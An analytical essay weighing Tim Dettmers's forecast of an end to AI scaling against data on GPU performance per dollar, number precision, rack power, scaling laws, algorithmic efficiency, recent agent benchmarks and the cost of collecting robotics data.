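Epoch AI calculates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 per cent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. Growth was only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak rate by the number of bits in the numbers it processes, so a chip scores no higher for handling twice as many numbers of half the length. By this measure, the GB300, a late Blackwell GPU, is about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 of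 2016.

The P100 had no tensor cores, the special units for multiplying matrices that Dettmers counts among the features manufacturers can add only once. The V100, which Nvidia released in 2017, had both tensor cores and HBM. Comparing it with later GPUs on 16-bit numbers therefore leaves out the gains from adding those features and shortening the numbers. The V100's price in the table, about $10,000 when new or $13,000 in 2025 dollars, is an assumption. The H100's price comes from Epoch AI, and the price of the GB200, an earlier Blackwell GPU, is derived from Epoch AI's figures.

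| | V100 | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price in 2025 dollars | 13,000 | 26,000 | 37,000 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 125 trillion | 990 trillion | 2,500 trillion |
| The same, per dollar | 9.6 billion | 38 billion | 68 billion |
| The same, per watt | 0.4 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2.1 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.9 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| The same, per dollar | 69 MB/s | 129 MB/s | 216 MB/s |

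A GB200 does seven times as much arithmetic per dollar as a V100 did, and five times as much per watt. Prices varied by buyer, but a V100 would have had to cost less than $1,900 in 2025 dollars to match the GB200's arithmetic per dollar. Sevenfold growth over about seven years is 32 per cent a year, which is slower than the recent rate but still substantial.

Memory bandwidth per dollar only tripled. Memory has therefore become more expensive relative to arithmetic, as Dettmers says, while still getting cheaper in itself.

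HBM also fits poorly into a list of one-off features, because engineers have kept improving it since they introduced it. Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin, reads its memory at 22 terabytes per second, 24 times as fast as the V100.

Chip prices also include profit. In Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e delivers nearly six times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100. This is partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners little more than the cost of production, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. Performance per dollar can therefore change with competition even when the technology stays the same. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for its 2028 financial year. Purchase prices also leave out electricity, cooling and buildings, as Our World in Data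 notes in *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025).

### Shorter numbers

Halving the number of bits in each number halves the data to store and move, and shrinks the multiplication circuits by more than half. But a 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256, and a 4-bit number only 16. Chips therefore store 4-bit numbers in small blocks that share a scaling factor. Nvidia's format has an 8-bit factor for every 16 numbers, so each number takes up 4.5 bits on average.

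Lowering numerical precision is nearly exhausted as a source of progress. From 4 bits, precision can be halved only twice more, to 2 bits and then to 1. Dettmers concluded from his own research that further changes would only trade memory for speed, or the reverse.

Nvidia still relied heavily on short numbers for Rubin, which it began selling in volume in 2026. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia doubled the width of the tensor cores for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers but left it unchanged for 16-bit numbers, so 16-bit performance rose only 1.6-fold over Blackwell. Memory bandwidth rose 2.75-fold, so for once it improved faster than 16-bit arithmetic.

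Within a single number format, progress has been slower but steady. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman (2024) estimates it at about 35 per cent a year.

### Racks and electricity

Rubin GPUs, like the earlier Blackwell GPUs, come in racks of 72, but a Rubin rack uses more power. Hashrate Index gives 190 to 230 kilowatts for a Vera Rubin rack, compared with about 130 for a Blackwell GB200 rack. The table combines these figures with the specifications of both racks, and the Rubin specifications come from Wccftech.

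| Per rack | GB200 | Vera Rubin | Growth | Growth per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 180 quadrillion | 288 quadrillion | 1.6 times | 0.9–1.1 times |
| 4-bit operations per second, in training | 720 quadrillion | 2,500 quadrillion | 3.5 times | 2.0–2.4 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 576 TB/s | 1,580 TB/s | 2.7 times | 1.6–1.9 times |

Nvidia's newest GPU generation, Rubin, gives almost no gain per watt for 16-bit arithmetic. This is the best evidence for Dettmers's view of GPUs, although it covers only one generation and Nvidia didn't design Rubin mainly for 16-bit work.

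Training speeds show a similar pattern. NVIDIA (2026) published results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy. On seven tests, each GPU in a Vera Rubin rack did 1.4 to 2 times as much work as one in a GB300 rack. The largest gain was on DeepSeek-V3, where 1,024 GPUs took 4.14 minutes instead of 8.03. A GB300 rack draws roughly 140 kilowatts, so if both racks ran at their rated power, the Vera Rubin rack's work per watt ranged from slightly lower than the GB300's to about 50% higher.

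The gains are much larger for running finished models. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that early samples running DeepSeek's R1 model produced 5.4 times as much output per megawatt as a GB200 rack, and five times as much per dollar. Nvidia's own figures are higher. *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026) reports a claim of about ten times as many tokens per megawatt, and *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) gives more than ten times for AI agents. These ratios depend on the model, the length of the text and how quickly each user gets an answer. Even the fivefold gain exceeds what the rack's specifications would suggest.

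The extra gain may have the same sources as it did in the previous generation, Blackwell. SemiAnalysis found that each GPU in a GB300 rack produced about 17 times as many tokens as an H100 when both used 8-bit numbers and the best available settings. Blackwell's peak rate and memory bandwidth are only about 2.3 to 2.5 times those of the H100. Most of the remaining sevenfold gain probably comes from linking 72 GPUs closely enough to share one large model. Switching to 4-bit numbers raised the total advantage to 32-fold. Three software improvements also raised the output of a Blackwell GPU from about 1,000 tokens a second to 14,000.

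The rack-level gains that Dettmers expected to run out in 2026 or 2027 did not run out in 2026. Nvidia's Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale, according to *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026). Shilov also reported rumours, which Huang did not address, that Nvidia had delayed its next rack design, Kyber, from 2027 to 2028. If the rumours are true, progress could appear to end in 2027 simply because no new rack came out that year.

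### When transistors stop shrinking

Epoch AI, like Dettmers, has forecast an end to GPU progress. Its 2022 paper *Predicting GPU Performance* used data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all the improvement in performance. Epoch AI assumed that transistors could not shrink below about 0.7 nanometres, which it took to be roughly the size of a silicon atom, and that each core needs a minimum number of transistors. Its median dates for reaching these limits were 2030 and 2033. It expected performance to level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second on 32-bit numbers.

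Rubin performs 1.3 × 10^14 such operations per second, which is already within the predicted range. The top of that range is still nearly eight times Rubin's rate.

Epoch AI's forecast excluded tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic in AI, as well as stacked chips and improvements to memory. With tensor cores, Rubin performs 4 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, about 30 times its 32-bit figure. The forecast is a good reason to expect slower progress in the 2030s, but it doesn't support a peak in 2018.

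### What equal steps cost

The rule that linear progress needs exponential resources has a firm basis in language models. During training, a model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. Some loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest follows a power law:

excess loss = k × C^(−a)

Here C is the amount of computation, and k and a are constants. Measurements by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022 imply that a is about 0.15 when developers choose the best model size for their budget. Ten times as much computation then cuts the excess loss by 29 per cent, and a hundred times as much halves it. Each further halving takes another factor of 100, so three halvings need a million times the original computation.

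Reducing the excess loss in steps of equal size is even harder, because each step multiplies the computation by more than the last. If the excess loss starts at 1, cutting it to 0.9 takes twice the computation. Going from 0.5 to 0.4 takes more than four times the computation used to reach 0.5, and going from 0.2 to 0.1 takes a hundred times the computation used to reach 0.2.

But loss is a poor measure of usefulness. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that fails on 4 per cent of steps completes the task 1.7 per cent of the time. Halving the failure rate per step three times raises the completion rate to 13 per cent, then 37, then 61. Slow progress in prediction can become fast progress in finished work in this way, although nobody has shown that mistakes in real work fall at the same rate as loss. The effect fades as the completion rate nears 100 per cent.

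Costs have been rising exponentially, as Dettmers argues. In Epoch AI's data, spending on AI chips grew 16-fold, from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. Companies therefore bought about 40 times as much computing power, mostly by spending more. Spending grew 2.7-fold a year, and at that rate it would match the world's economic output in about six years. It will have to slow down well before then, and progress will depend more on better chips and algorithms.

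### Doing more with the same computation

A better algorithm can reach the same loss with less computation. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months makes computation 2.8 times as effective each year. With performance per dollar also rising 49 per cent a year, a fixed budget would buy the equivalent of 4.2 times as much computation each year. At that rate, it would take about three years to reach the hundredfold increase that halves the excess loss, or between four and five at the slow end of the range for algorithms.

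Later work makes this trend look less dependable. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to find out where the gains had come from. The earlier estimate implied a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023, but the individual innovations they tested, by removing them from small models, accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from a single change, the switch from older networks that read text one word at a time to transformers. The advantage of transformers grows with the amount of computation, so algorithmic progress partly depends on scale.

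This fits Dettmers's view that most new ideas in a crowded field only refine old ones. If the transformer is close to optimal, developers cannot expect another gain of the same kind. But he has not shown that it is close to optimal, and the history also shows how much one new architecture can contribute.

Dettmers's own work shows what better methods can do with few resources. In 2024 he started with a model with 8 billion weights that solved almost none of the problems in SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software. The model often misspelled the names of functions, so he added a search for the closest real name, which raised its score to 7 per cent. Making sure it finished its commands to other programs raised this to 14 per cent. After further changes it reached 24 per cent, almost level with GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models.

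He and his colleagues later developed SERA, a cheap way to train coding agents. A larger model attempts to fix bugs, many of them imaginary, and a smaller model learns from the attempts. Repeating their basic result costs $500, but that excludes the cost of training the larger model. The method therefore makes existing abilities much cheaper to spread, but it is weaker evidence about the cost of creating new ones.

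### Models trained on older chips

Any improvements in chips and algorithms take time to show up in models. According to Together AI, Fu argued in December 2025 that models lag behind advances in hardware, because those in use had been trained on older chips and clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs had barely begun to contribute.

Epoch AI's sales figures support him. Nvidia began selling the GB200 in large numbers in the last quarter of 2024. Almost two years later, OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, which it trained on Blackwell GPUs. When Dettmers wrote in December 2025 that the year's improvements from scaling were "not impressive", many of the models he could judge by had been trained on chips from the period when performance per dollar hardly rose. By the same reasoning, Rubin's effect on training will mostly appear from 2027 onwards.

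The delay can hide a slowdown as well as an improvement. If chips stopped improving today, new models would keep benefiting from Rubin for another year or two.

### The year after the essay

Dettmers's forecast of an end to scaling has until December 2027 to come true. Capabilities were not levelling off when he made it. The day before his essay appeared, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* (2025) reported that its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, was rising by 15.5 points a year and had risen faster since the start of 2024 than before.

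The sharpest change since then is on the Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It gives AI agents projects that freelancers had completed for pay, and measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time achieved this on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent, compared with about 21 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. All these models run on conventional hardware.

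The score rose from one project in 40 to two in five within 13 months, so it has not plateaued. The best agent still falls short on most of the projects, which means it isn't AGI. Some of the improvement may have come from extra computation, because Fable 5.2 achieved its score at a high effort setting, which lets the model do more computation on each task.

In its November report *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research.

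Dettmers argues that growing resource needs rule out runaway self-improvement. METR's estimate shows that AI can already speed up the work of improving AI, at least for a while, but it doesn't show that this can continue without more chips. Success is also easiest to measure and train for on well-specified tasks.

Neither result separates the effect of scale from that of better methods. Larger training runs, more reinforcement learning, better tools and AI-assisted research all came in the same year. If better methods produced most of the gains, scaling could still stall when Dettmers predicted while AI kept improving. He allowed for something like this in the essay, warning that expensive hardware would become a liability if research brought larger gains than scale.

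Construction plans make a physical end to scaling in 2027 unlikely. SemiAnalysis counted 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction in October 2026 and expected companies to add more than 50 gigawatts in 2027. It described 2027 as largely settled but 2028 as less secure, mainly because Texas might stop issuing permits for a long time. That would be a political obstacle, and companies could respond by building elsewhere.

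### Robots and the price of data

None of these results covers physical work, which Dettmers includes in AGI. His main objection about physical work is that the data is expensive. Language models could start with text that people had already written, but no comparable record exists of the forces and movements involved in folding a shirt.

Memory is not the main obstacle here. π0, a robot model that the American company Physical Intelligence released in 2024, has 3.3 billion weights. If each weight takes up one byte, Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer small enough to fit in a robot, can read them all in about 12 milliseconds. That is fast enough to choose new movements 80 times a second, if memory is the only limit.

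Recent work supports his view that robots follow scaling laws like those of language models. Generalist AI, another American company, reported in November 2025 that it had trained its GEN-0 model on 270,000 hours of robots and people handling objects, and that results improved predictably with more data. *EgoScale*, a February 2026 paper by researchers led by Nvidia, describes a model trained on more than 20,000 hours of first-person video of people using their hands. Each doubling of the data reduced the prediction error by about the same amount, so equal gains needed exponentially more data, as Dettmers would expect. The training also helped a robot hand carry out real tasks. But the video showed people doing ordinary tasks, which costs less to record than having someone steer a robot.

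By a rough calculation, collecting a thousand times as much data as GEN-0 used would be a huge undertaking but not an impossible one. At an assumed $30 an hour, GEN-0's 270,000 hours would cost about $8 million, so a thousand times as much would cost about $8 billion. That is less than a seventh of what companies spent on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. It would also take 135,000 people working full-time for a year, though robots already at work could supply part of the data.

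Even a thousand times as much data may not be enough. GEN-0's 270,000 hours of data are more than twice the waking hours in a person's first 20 years, yet the model cannot do what a 20-year-old can. Dettmers's other objection, that the details of the physical world are too complex, may therefore be stronger than his objection about cost. A robot that works in one kitchen may fail in another because the cupboard has a different handle, and nobody knows how many such cases it has to see before it can cope with new ones.

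His claim that the remaining tasks aren't worth automating doesn't bear on whether a machine could do them. Companies might not build a robot to sew sleeves simply because human labour is cheaper. He also considers tasks one at a time. A robot that only unloads a dishwasher saves two minutes, as he says, but a general-purpose one could spread its cost over cleaning, cooking and laundry. At $15 an hour, one hour of housework a day is worth about $5,500 a year.

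Whether Dettmers's forecast is right depends on which work AGI must be able to do. If AGI means doing the cognitive work that people do at a computer, the best models still fail at much of it, but their progress in 2026 shows no sign of a barrier. Huang thinks they have already reached AGI. Dettmers's definition also requires robots that can do every kind of physical job, which two more years of rapid progress in language models might not produce. If AGI has not appeared by then because robots still lack data, his forecast could be right even if his account of memory and GPUs is wrong.
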